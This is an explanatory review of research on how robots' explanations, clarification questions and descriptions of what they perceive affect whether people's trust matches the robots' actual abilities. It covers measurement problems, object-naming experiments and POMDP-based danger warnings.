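# How a robot's explanations and efforts to reach shared meaning affect people's trust in it

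## What trust calibration and shared meaning are, and how they are measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how much the machine deserves that trust, or the process of reaching that match. Shared meaning is a match between what a person intends by a word, an instruction or a priority and the interpretation on which the machine acts. Researchers in human-robot interaction study both because someone who works with a robot has to decide, often quickly, whether to follow its advice, hand it a task or monitor it. The robot can influence those decisions by explaining a choice, asking what an instruction meant or describing what its sensors detect. Experiments are needed to find out whether this improves calibration or only increases trust, and the answer depends heavily on what the experimenters measure.

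### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of why people rely too much or too little on machines such as autopilots. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, an expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal. They distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person does. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

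Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, namely how far it actually deserves to be relied on for a given task in given conditions. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) stress that it depends on context, since a robot that moves predictably can still make harmful contact, and a friendly shape can raise expectations before the robot has done anything to justify them.

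A person overtrusts a robot when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and undertrusts it when their trust falls short (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust"). Lee and See give two examples of overtrust in automation. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers because they undertrusted them, and lost the benefits of using them.

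Lee and See also define the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the machine and particular times. With high functional specificity, a person may trust a robot's map and doubt its speech recognition. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as conditions alter the robot's capability, instead of staying at a long-run average.

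People base this attitude on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly supply process and purpose, and people then infer performance from them. This inference can be wrong, because a robot may explain its method clearly but carry it out badly. Lee and See thought that information of all three kinds could improve calibration, but warned that making it available would not be enough.

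### A search robot in clear and smoky rooms

An invented example shows the difference between trust and calibration. A robot advises a firefighter on whether someone is in a room. Its advice is right in 90% of clear rooms and 50% of smoky ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Without the robot, the firefighter is right in 70% of both.

| When the firefighter follows the robot | Right in clear rooms | Right in smoky rooms | Right overall |
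|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Never | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Only in clear rooms | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Only in smoky rooms | 70% | 50% | 60% |

A higher trust score alone is no evidence of better calibration. Suppose the robot starts to explain itself, and this impresses a firefighter so much that she follows it everywhere instead of only in clear rooms. Her score on a trust questionnaire would very likely rise, but her accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. A colleague who went from always ignoring the robot to always obeying it would report far more trust but find exactly as many people as before.

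Trust must also match the robot's accuracy in each situation, not just on average. The robot is 70% accurate overall, so a firefighter who expects 70% accuracy in every room is right on average. But she expects 20 percentage points too little in clear rooms and 20 too much in smoky ones. Her trust lacks temporal specificity, so it doesn't help her decide when to listen to the robot. She can at least see smoke for herself, but she would depend on the robot to tell her about a dirty lens, and an account of what it perceives could help her then.

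In this example, every room has a correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration requires such an answer and a stable standard for judging the machine, and that researchers have extended the idea to decisions that have neither. They imagine a hiker in fog whose decision aid correctly recommends the left-hand path as the shorter one. But the path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The aid was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker's safety also depended on shelter. They also point out that an AI system can change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging it. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems like checking rooms, where their objection has little force. It applies much more strongly when a person and a robot still have to settle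 which goals matter, such as how much danger to accept in order to search one more room.

### Common ground

Partners need to understand each other to settle what matters. Common ground is what two partners both know or accept, and each believes the other knows or accepts. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there and also believe that they both expect this.

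People build common ground through a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. In the presentation phase, one partner puts forward an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and the contribution is complete only when the first partner accepts that evidence. In a recorded conversation they discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, he speaks the words of his question at the start but does not succeed in asking it until she answers.

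Evidence of understanding varies in strength. A query such as "have a car?" is negative evidence, a sign that something has gone wrong. Positive evidence includes a nod or an "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that fits. A fitting next turn is especially informative because it shows how the listener understood the words. Clark and Brennan illustrate a misunderstanding with a film scene in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish.

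Clark and Brennan also separate hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. This distinction matters for robots because a programmer can have a robot reply "OK" once its software has transcribed an instruction correctly, which is equivalent only to hearing it. When a person says "OK", it usually signals that they have also understood the instruction.

Partners need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes, a standard that Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, and they try to keep their joint effort low while they reach it. A robot that confirmed every word would meet a very high standard but exhaust its partner. Clark observes that chatbots have no life history and belong to no profession or town, so people have few clues to what they can take for granted with them. A nuclear physicist talking to a chatbot, for example,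 will wonder whether it can follow talk of leptons. Firefighters face a similar problem when they tell a robot to "clear" a room. They mean that it should search the room and confirm that nobody is inside, but the robot's software may map the word to removing the furniture.

### Meaning-alignment behaviour

A meaning-alignment behaviour is anything a robot visibly does to find or close such a gap. Examples include asking "do you want me to look for people?", restating the instruction, describing what the cameras show and reordering tasks to suit the person's priorities.

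The label is a convenient name for several lines of research, whose researchers do not all read one another's work. These cover dialogue (including robots that learn a person's names for objects), explanation, trust repair after mistakes, joint action, and value alignment. On value alignment, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied teams that pursue several goals of unequal importance in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) connect some of these lines in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. They propose that justified trust grows from mutual understanding, in which the robot interprets people's actions and intentions, and people understand the robot's through its explanations and movements that reveal its goal. They warn that a robot with social skills but without this transparency can cause blind trust. Theirs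 is a position paper that suggests a direction for experiments but reports no results.

Research groups use "alignment" to mean different things. Dana Kulić and colleagues argue in *Nature Electronics* that human-robot teams depend on it. According to CSIRO (2026), the Australian science agency that took part in the work, they mean a shared and current understanding of each teammate's capabilities, of the task and situation, and of roles and timing. That is much broader than agreement about a word. Kulić and colleagues also argue that more communication is not always better, since it can add workload and distraction, and they call for better ways to measure alignment and to identify when a lack of it matters. Because the term is so broad, a finding about one kind of alignment, such as agreement on names for objects, may not hold for another, such as shared priorities. A robot that shares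 a person's priorities may still misjudge when to hand over a tool.

A person's belief that the robot shares their meaning, goals or priorities (perceived alignment) can differ from the agreement a researcher would measure (actual alignment). The instruction to clear a room illustrates each combination of perceived and actual alignment.

| | The robot's interpretation matches the person's | The robot's interpretation differs |
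|---|---|---|
| **The person believes they agree** | The robot says that it will look for people, the firefighter confirms, and it searches the room. | The robot says "OK", the firefighter moves on, and it starts to push the furniture out. |
| **The person believes they disagree** | The robot goes round by a second door to search the room, and the firefighter, seeing it leave, thinks that it has misunderstood. | The robot asks which furniture to move first, and the firefighter realises that it has the wrong idea. |

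Before the robot asked about the furniture, the firefighter believed that all was well. The question lowered her perceived alignment but helped the team, because she could then correct the mistake. An experimenter who gave her a questionnaire right after the question would record the robot's most useful act as a failure. Conversely, a fluent "OK" can raise perceived alignment without changing actual alignment.

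Even a robot whose alignment with a person is actual, not just perceived, can be untrustworthy. It may interpret "clear the room" exactly as a firefighter does but be unable to see through the smoke. In Lee and See's terms, agreement about goals is relevant to the purpose basis of trust but is weak evidence of performance. If perceived alignment makes people trust the robot's ability to see as well as its intentions, they will overtrust it.

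### What each measure of trust misses

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure someone's trust in a robot, but different questionnaires measure different aspects of it. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. On one, people judged what percentage of the time the robot was reliable; the other included statements about feelings, such as whether the way the robot moved made them uneasy. A robot could plausibly score well on the first and badly on the second. It also matters when trust is measured. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that much research still relies on one global rating, although calibration concerns how trust relates to capability and changes as people learn.

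Researchers disagree less than they once did about whether the highest trust score is the best one. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about paying by face, and matched their questionnaire scores to phrases running from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They recommend reading the highest answer as a possible sign of overtrust and a moderate-to-high one as healthy. The warning is sensible, but it cannot settle any particular case, because the right amount of trust depends on how well the system works. Complete trust might be about right for a very good system, while even moderate trust is too much for a bad one. Respondents watched short videos and judged hypothetical systems, and nobody compared their answers with how well a system worked.

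Counting how often people follow advice gets closer to what they would actually do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a common measure, the number of decisions that match the robot's recommendation divided by the total number of decisions. This measure can mislead badly, as the search robot example shows. Suppose that each answer is yes or no and that the firefighter's errors are independent of the robot's. A firefighter who ignores the robot will then match it 58% of the time by coincidence. The best policy, following the robot only in clear rooms, gives a match rate of 75%, while the worst, following it only in smoky rooms, gives 83%. Some researchers therefore also count how often people switch from their own answer to the machine's, which removes most of the coincidence but does not measure whether the switch was wise.

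People may follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as saving effort or lacking the time to check it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points to experiments in which people's trust ratings did not match their actions, and recommends collecting both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats ratings as a measure of trust and behaviour as a measure of reliance, which it considers separate things. On that view, it is not a contradiction if explanations raise people's ratings without changing their behaviour.

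With a mobile robot, researchers can also record how long people leave it unwatched. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) bases its model on the expectation that people who trust a robot more will monitor it less and interrupt it less often. But how much people watch also depends on what else is worth doing. In *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019), 32 participants played a robotics student who had an hour to divide between monitoring a robot and grading exam papers for pay. If grading paid more, a sensible participant might watch the robot less without trusting it any more. Bodily signals have a similar weakness, since a fast heartbeat can reflect stress from any source.

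To test understanding, a researcher might ask the firefighter to predict whether the robot will be right in the next room, or to rank her priorities so the list can be compared with the robot's. Such tests come nearest to measuring actual alignment, and they can show whether people learned anything from an explanation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* reports that some researchers count understanding among the objective measures of trust. That is a mistake if they assume that understanding and trust always rise together. A firefighter who has learned that the robot is guessing in smoke understands it better and should trust it less there. She also may not use in a burning building what she knows in a quiet test.

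### Measuring the match itself

These measures show whether trust is calibrated only when they are compared with what the robot can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that attempted this comparison. They excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because judging whether a rise in trust is appropriate requires information about the system's ability.

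The 96 studies most often tested whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This shows whether people rank the systems correctly, but not whether they trust each one the right amount. A firefighter might expect a search robot to be right in 95% of clear rooms and 85% of smoky ones. That ranking is correct, but if the robot is right far less often in smoke, the firefighter badly overtrusts it there. Other researchers correlated trust with capability. This shows whether trust changes with capability, but the correlation can be strong even when trust changes too much or too little.

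The remaining approach compares participants' behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Since the experimenters knew how reliable the aid was, they could calculate how many images a participant should delegate, and class 18 as too many and 10 as too few. This approach comes closest to the search-robot table, but it requires a task for which the best policy can be calculated, and a participant who delegates too much may just be tired rather than too trusting.

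A calibration measure that runs during an interaction has to estimate both sides as it goes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a testbed that does so for a chatbot, with 15 participants working on hiring, financial or legal tasks. It computes an estimate H of the person's trust and an estimate M of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1, and subtracts:

Δ = H − M

The testbed records overtrust if Δ is greater than a threshold τ, undertrust if Δ is less than −τ, and well-calibrated trust if Δ is in between. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks.

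The formula is appealing because its sign shows the direction of the error, in addition to the size. For the firefighter who expects 70% everywhere, it gives −0.2 in clear rooms and +0.2 in smoky ones, but zero when M is the robot's average accuracy. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide first which conditions M describes.

Choosing M proved hard in practice. Ding and colleagues set M to 0.925 at the start of every session, the score of the underlying language model on a general knowledge test. Participants' starting trust, estimated from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "undertrust", although participants had rated their intention to trust the chatbot at about 5 out of 7. After that, M changed only when an observer noted a good or bad event and judged how serious it was. Choosing M would be even harder for a robot, because light, smoke and floor surfaces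 can change its abilities from one room to the next.

H is also hard to measure. The testbed infers it from whether the participant accepts each answer, weighted at about 85%, and from the participant's ratings. In 16 of 25 cases where the answers got worse, H did not change. The participants may have missed the fault, or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway, and H cannot be used to tell which. Observers also lowered M before the participant had seen the faulty answer, so a period of apparent overtrust could simply mean that the participant had not yet had a chance to react. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently shown the scales for H and M to be comparable, so it is unclear what a gap of 0.1 between them means.

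Their logs suggest that explanations and corrections have different effects. When the chatbot added an explanation, H rose in 7 of 10 cases and M in none. When people already overtrusted the chatbot, explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while corrected answers narrowed it in all six. These counts don't establish cause, because the study was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person controls part of a system that participants believe is autonomous, and that person chose when to intervene. The scoring rules also guaranteed that a correction would raise M and that added context would not. The same arithmetic applies to robots, though. An explanation that doesn't change a robot's abilities can narrow the gap for someone who undertrusts the robot by raising their trust. For someone who already overtrusts it, the explanation helps only if it lowers their trust, for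 instance by revealing a limit they hadn't noticed.

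## A robot that learns the names of objects

A robot can reveal a limit of its abilities by describing what its cameras detect. Chai, She and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, tested whether such descriptions help a person and a robot agree on the names of objects. They recorded whether the person believed the robot had learned the names and how many it had actually learned, so we can directly compare perceived and actual alignment.

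The robot was a NAO, a small humanoid, facing a table with ten everyday objects. Each participant had a printout with secret names for six of them (such as "Bill" for a green cup) and had to teach the robot these names by talking to it. Twenty-four people from the Michigan State University campus each did four tasks, each with a different scene, which gave 96 dialogues. A task counted as complete when the participant believed that the robot had learned all six names.

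The researchers controlled which objects the robot could recognise so that its view of the table would differ from the person's. The robot failed to recognise 10% or 30% of the objects when their perception was similar, and 60% or 90% when it differed greatly. It still detected the colour, size and position of objects it could not recognise, so where a person saw a blue can, the robot might detect only a blue object.

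### How the robot linked words to objects

A hidden researcher typed out what participants said, which kept speech recognition errors out of the experiment. Software did the rest. It identified the objects mentioned in each sentence, with their properties and relations, and determined whether a word such as "it" referred to something already under discussion.

From this the software built two graphs. The dialogue graph had a point for each object that either speaker had mentioned, labelled with the properties they had given it, and lines for relations such as "behind". The vision graph had a point for each object that the cameras had detected, with its measured colour, size and position and, if recognition had worked, its type. To understand the participant, the robot had to match one graph to the other. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated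 Human-Robot Dialogue*, write the problem as:

θ* = arg max f(θ)

Here θ is one possible assignment of phrases to detected objects, and f(θ) scores how well it fits. The score combines how well each phrase describes its object (for example, whether the measured colour counts as "blue") with how well the objects' positions match each stated relation. The robot chooses θ*, the assignment with the highest score, even if some details don't match.

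In the researchers' example, a participant asks about a blue can behind a car. The robot has detected two objects of exactly the same blue, one that its software has classified as a notebook and one that it can't classify. The unclassified object is the better match because it is closer behind the car and could be a can. Spatial relations like this help most when recognition is poor. On recorded dialogues in which a simple vision program misrecognised 85% of the objects, a version of the method still found the right object in 66% of those cases.

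The robot's confidence in the match determined its reply. In the low-effort condition it only accepted, checked or rejected what the participant had said. In the high-effort condition it also described what it perceived.

| Confidence in the match | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | "Got it" | "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric" |
| 25% to just under 80% | "I think I see it, is that correct?" | "I see something there, is that orange bottle Eric?" |
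| Under 25% | "I don't see it" | The same, plus a mention of an orange bottle that it does see |

The robot pointed at objects in both conditions, and it stored a name only after the participant accepted its confirmation. The idea of volunteering descriptions came from an earlier experiment with pairs of people, in which one partner saw a degraded version of the picture. In one pair, the partner with the degraded picture was told about a blue cup and answered that it was not a cup but a blue square. The other partner accepted "square" and used the square as a landmark for the next object.

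### What people believed and what the robot had learned

When the robot described what it perceived, participants were much less likely to think they had finished. The table gives results for the 24 dialogues in each condition. Its last column comes from a second round, in which participants repeated their unfinished tasks while a hidden person corrected the software's interpretation of their language.

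| Perception | Robot's effort | Dialogues that the person believed complete | Average names right in those dialogues (of 6) | Average names right in repeats believed complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Low | 17 | 3.47 | 4.75 |
| Similar | High | 6 | 3.67 | 4.36 |
| Very different | Low | 14 | 2.36 | 3.25 |
| Very different | High | 6 | 3.67 | 4.50 |

The drop from 17 to 6 is statistically significant, but the drop from 14 to 6 is only marginally significant. False beliefs were common however the robot replied. Participants who thought all six names were settled were right about fewer than four on average. Their beliefs were least accurate when the robot recognised little and said only "Got it".

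Chai and colleagues conclude that a robot that accepts a name by saying only "Got it" leads people to believe in a shared understanding that does not exist. The reply doesn't show which object the robot has in mind, and its pointing is too imprecise to show this on a crowded table. If the robot adds that it sees an orange bottle, a participant who meant the cup can notice the mistake. In their 2016 article, they add that a false belief in common ground does more harm than a failure to reach it. That is plausible for a robot that will later be asked to fetch "Bill", because its owner would have no warning that it will bring the wrong object. But they did not measure the harm from either outcome, and a robot that leaves 18 of 24 naming tasks unfinished is also of little use.

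### Did the descriptions expose false agreement?

The drop in belief is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Participants had to keep talking until they believed they had finished or until the researchers stopped them because the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes. All 53 dialogues without perceived agreement therefore ended because progress had stalled. This measure does not distinguish participants who had caught the robot in an error from those whose sentences the software could not process.

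The software had more trouble tracking references in one of the high-effort conditions. When the robot describes an object, it adds something new to the conversation, and the participant's next "it" may refer to that. When perception differed greatly, the software tracked such references correctly 74.2% of the time with low effort but only 60.5% with high effort. When perception was similar, the figures were 65.1% and 60.5%, and the difference was not significant. Poor tracking could therefore explain part of the drop from 14 to 6, but it is a less convincing explanation for the larger drop from 17 to 6. The time limit may have contributed to the larger drop, since longer replies leave room for fewer exchanges in three minutes, but nobody tested this.

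The accuracy of the completed dialogues is another test of whether descriptions expose false agreement. If they do, they should mostly reduce wrong names and leave correct ones alone. Multiplying the averages in the table by the number of dialogues gives rough counts. When perception was similar, high effort cut the names that people wrongly believed settled by two-thirds, from about 43 to 14. But it cut correctly settled names by almost as much, from about 59 to 22, and a robot that simply failed more often would produce the same pattern. When perception differed greatly, wrong names fell from about 51 to 14, while correct ones fell only from 33 to 22. In that condition the descriptions do seem to have removed errors selectively, although the high-effort figure comes from just six dialogues and the overall effect of effort on accuracy was marginal (p = 0.083).

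The repeated tasks best support the researchers' account, because the hidden person had removed most of the language errors. When the robot's perception differed greatly from the participant's, the describing robot had 4.50 names right and the other robot had 3.25. When their perception was similar, describing made no clear difference. The statistical interaction between perception and effort was significant (p = 0.010), which makes sense because a description is most informative when the two views differ. But the comparison is fragile, because participants had already practised on the same scenes, only 28 of the 53 repeats ended in perceived agreement, and the condition with similar perception and low effort had only seven unfinished tasks to repeat.

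Together, these results make it likely that when the robot recognised few of the objects, describing its perception improved its accuracy. They don't show how much of the drop in belief came from participants noticing errors. Asking participants after each name whether they thought the robot had it right would have shown this.

Describing objects can also make the software's task easier. When a robot itself introduces "a blue square", the phrase is already tied to a specific detected object. Chai and colleagues report that their earlier software, from 2013, used these known references to link the two graphs. Its accuracy in finding the target objects rose by more than 18 percentage points in a test on the recorded dialogues between people.

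Chai and colleagues did not measure trust. A participant could believe that the robot had learned all the names and still not trust it to carry a glass. When the robot admits to seeing only "something", a participant might admire the admission, or might decide that the robot can barely see and trust it less. If the robot fails to recognise 90% of the objects, losing some trust in its eyesight would bring that trust closer to the robot's actual ability.

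### When people can see what the machine has done

A description substitutes for a direct view of the robot's interpretation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much that view matters when the partner is a language model with no body. In their puzzle task, a Helper who knows the target pattern tells a Worker which four of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, and where. Forty people each solved four puzzles by text chat with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the others. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's board.

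Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Each pair finished a puzzle by agreeing that it was solved, so a wrong final pattern usually meant a false agreement like those in the naming task. In experiments with two people, partners who lose the shared view make up for it by asking and correcting more, but in these pairs both clarifications and corrections became rarer.

Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stop asking questions when their questions lead nowhere. In the chat logs, one participant asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece. If people do stop asking for this reason, a machine's poor answers can discourage its partner from checking, and the remaining "ok" and "done" messages look like agreement. The model also failed to retain corrections, even with the shared view. It placed a piece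 the wrong way round, was told to turn it, and made the same mistake in the next puzzle.

Participants adopted some of the model's vocabulary. The software numbered each piece, and when the model mentioned these numbers, people began to write "ID16" instead of describing a pattern. The model kept repeating its own long descriptions. Shared labels make instructions less ambiguous, but accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. The study tested one model, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that the details may not carry over to other systems.

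### Confirmation and copied words

People say they want robots to check what a person meant. Bossens and Evers (2022), in *Trust in Language Grounding*, surveyed 149 members of the public about a cleaning robot that kills germs with ultraviolet light. In one video, a person asks the robot to clean the hallway. There are two hallways, so the robot heads for the nearer one and asks whether it is the right one. Half of the respondents (50.3%) called this ability extremely important for trusting that the robot understands language, and another 43% called it important.

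These answers provide little evidence about clarification in particular, because respondents rated all six abilities, including keeping to a deadline and learning from feedback, about equally, with averages between 3.2 and 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. People tend to say yes when asked whether a useful ability matters. The open question was more informative. Thirty people volunteered that the robot should confirm the task in dialogue, for instance by repeating the command or asking whether it had understood correctly, and 21 said that repeated success at the task would be enough. Bossens and Evers measured what people think would affect their trust, and no respondent had to depend on the robot.

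Repeating the command is a risky form of confirmation. In Clark and Brennan's terms, it shows that the robot has heard the words but not that it has understood them. A robot that hears "the orange bottle is Eric" and replies "the orange bottle is Eric" may have attached the name to the wrong object. The reply is informative only if the robot takes "orange" and "bottle" from its own cameras. Even Chai and colleagues' robot, in their example, reused a word it had just learned from the participant. It first reported an unknown blue object and then, once the participant had confirmed that the object was called a can, referred to it as "the blue can".

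Some evidence suggests that lexical alignment, the reuse of a partner's words, makes answers seem more trustworthy. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, showed people pairs of written answers to the same question, edited so that only one feature differed. People trusted the answer that repeated more of the question's words in 58% of choices, and the other answer in 32%. All of these answers were correct, and the participants knew it, so the result doesn't show that alignment leads people to accept errors.

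The same researchers also compared language models of the time. Versions of GPT-3 repeated far more of the user's words than a smaller system trained for the task, but experts judged fewer of their answers faithful to the conversation and the source text. The version of GPT-3 that could consult documents gave faithful answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the smaller system. Yet participants chose that version's answers more than twice as often as the smaller system's. Almost half of the answers they chose were unfaithful, although they had the correct passage in front of them. Chiesurin and colleagues suspect that the repeated words influenced these choices, but GPT-3's answers were also longer and more often full sentences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying. These models are now outdated, but a system can still copy a user's words without becoming more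 accurate.

Copying a user's words has benefits that don't depend on deception. Spillner and Wenig (2021), in *Talk to Me on My Level*, found that a chatbot that adapted to its users' language made them less frustrated and the task feel like less work. In *The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations*, people whose agent used their words remembered and understood its explanation better than those whose agent did not. Better understanding could help people judge a system more accurately, but this experiment tested how well they understood a set of causes and effects, not their trust in the agent.

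When people talk with a physical robot, it may matter who adopts whose words. *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (Asano, Litman and colleagues, 2022) analysed 38 students who taught ratio problems over video to a NAO robot named Emma. Students reported more rapport with Emma when she used more of their expressions (a correlation of 0.34), and less when they used more of hers (−0.33). Emma's replies were scripted, so any match with a student's words was accidental. Asano and colleagues suggest that these matches made students feel understood, while students who felt that Emma was stuck resorted to her vocabulary. If so, how smoothly the conversation went would explain both the rapport and the pattern of copying. Rapport is also different from trust, since a student can like Emma and still doubt her ability to solve the problems.

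### Questions that suggest willingness

Asking for clarification avoids the weakness of copying, because the question shows what the robot is unsure about. But it can also mislead people about what the robot is willing to do. If a person says "punch the student" and the robot asks "Alice or Bob?", it sounds ready to punch one of them. Listeners normally assume that a speaker asks only for information that matters, and the choice between Alice and Bob matters only to someone who might obey. Many dialogue systems ask such questions as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the action is allowed, so the person hears the question even if the robot then refuses.

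Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, found this effect with 60 people who read a short dialogue, and then again with video. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), they showed 58 people a Pepper robot, a 1.2-metre humanoid, in a laboratory. One group watched a man tell it to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the left or right one. The other group saw the same exchange, except that the man told the robot to inspect the computer. Before and after watching, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether knocking over a computer was permissible and whether the robot would think so.

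Both ratings rose more in the group that had heard about knocking over a computer, by about one standard deviation. People came to think the robot had fewer scruples and became more tolerant of the act themselves. But the groups had heard different requests as well as different questions, so, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the man's request alone might have changed the ratings.

Their later experiment largely removes that objection. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), 80 people watched a man ask Pepper to steal "the cash box" when there were two. The request was the same for everyone, but in one group the robot asked which box he meant, and in the other it said that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden. Those who heard the question thought the robot more willing to consider theft permissible. They also rated the theft as more permissible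 themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker. The robot's reply must therefore have made a difference. Without a group that heard no reply, it is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from the question weakening the norm and how much from the refusal strengthening it. The video also stopped before the questioning robot would have refused, and seeing that refusal might have corrected the impression.

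The refusing robot used a new procedure that simulates every interpretation of a request before the robot speaks and checks whether each action is both allowed and possible. If several interpretations pass, the robot asks the person to choose among only those. If none passes, it explains why it cannot carry out any of them. If exactly one passes, it says it assumes the person meant that one and starts. For example, if asked to "get the vase" when one vase is plastic and the other is too fragile to touch, the robot says it assumes the person means the plastic one and goes to fetch it.

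Participants judged the refusing robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. Jackson and Williams expect people to lose trust in a robot that seems willing when it is not, but they did not measure trust in any of these experiments. Their procedure also depends on the robot having a complete view of the room. If the person means a third vase that the robot has not detected, the robot will set off for the wrong one, and the person has to object to its stated assumption in time. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot wait for confirmation wherever such a mistake would have serious consequences.

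## A scouting robot that explains its danger warnings

A robot that wrongly calls a building safe could get someone killed. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, studied this kind of advice with an online game that puts the player in much the same position as the firefighter with the search robot. A simulated robot scouts the buildings of a foreign town and tells the player whether each one is safe. The player then enters with or without protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team has to restart its search of the town. But the gear takes 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, so wearing it everywhere is slow.

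The robot had a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for picking up conversations. For half the players, all three worked, and the robot's advice was always right. For the other half, the camera could not detect gunmen, so the robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Players found out whether the advice was right when they entered a building.

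### From a sensor reading to a sentence

The robot chooses its advice by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, including hidden facts such as whether there are gunmen inside.
- A, the robot's possible actions, such as declaring a building safe or dangerous.
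- P, the probability of each result of an action, such as an injury to the player after a "safe".
- Ω, the possible observations, which here are mostly sensor readings.
- O, the probability of each observation in each state.
- R, the reward, which rises with the number of buildings searched and the player's health, and falls as time passes.

Since the robot cannot observe the hidden facts directly, it keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state. Scanning a building does not change what is inside, so after a reading ω the new belief in a state s is:

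b′(s) = O(ω | s) b(s) / Σ O(ω | s′) b(s′)

The sum runs over all possible states s′. The software multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then picks the declaration with the higher expected reward.

Here is one warning worked through with invented sensor figures. Before the scan, the robot puts the chance of dangerous chemicals at 20%. Its chemical sensor detects them 95% of the time when they are present, and raises a false alarm in 4% of clean buildings. The sensor goes off, so the new belief is:

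b′(danger) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

In a later version of the game, using the protective gear added 40 seconds in total and an injury added three minutes. With an 86% chance of danger, going in without it would add about two and a half minutes on average. That is much longer than using the gear would take, so the robot would declare the building dangerous.

To explain itself, the robot fills in a sentence template from one part of the model. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, describe a template for each part. In this example they would produce sentences like these:

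| Part of the model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Action (A) | "I think the place is dangerous." |
| Belief about the state (S) | "I am 86% confident about this assessment." |
| Likely result (P) | "There is an 86% chance of injury without protective gear." |
| Observation (Ω) | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Sensor accuracy (O) | "My chemical sensor raises a false alarm in 4% of clean buildings." |
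| Reward (R) | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

People wrote the templates, but the numbers come from the same calculation that produced the advice. The explanation therefore accurately reflects the robot's model, although the model may be wrong about the world. The faulty robot's model did not account for a broken camera, so the robot treated "no gunmen seen" as good evidence that there were none.

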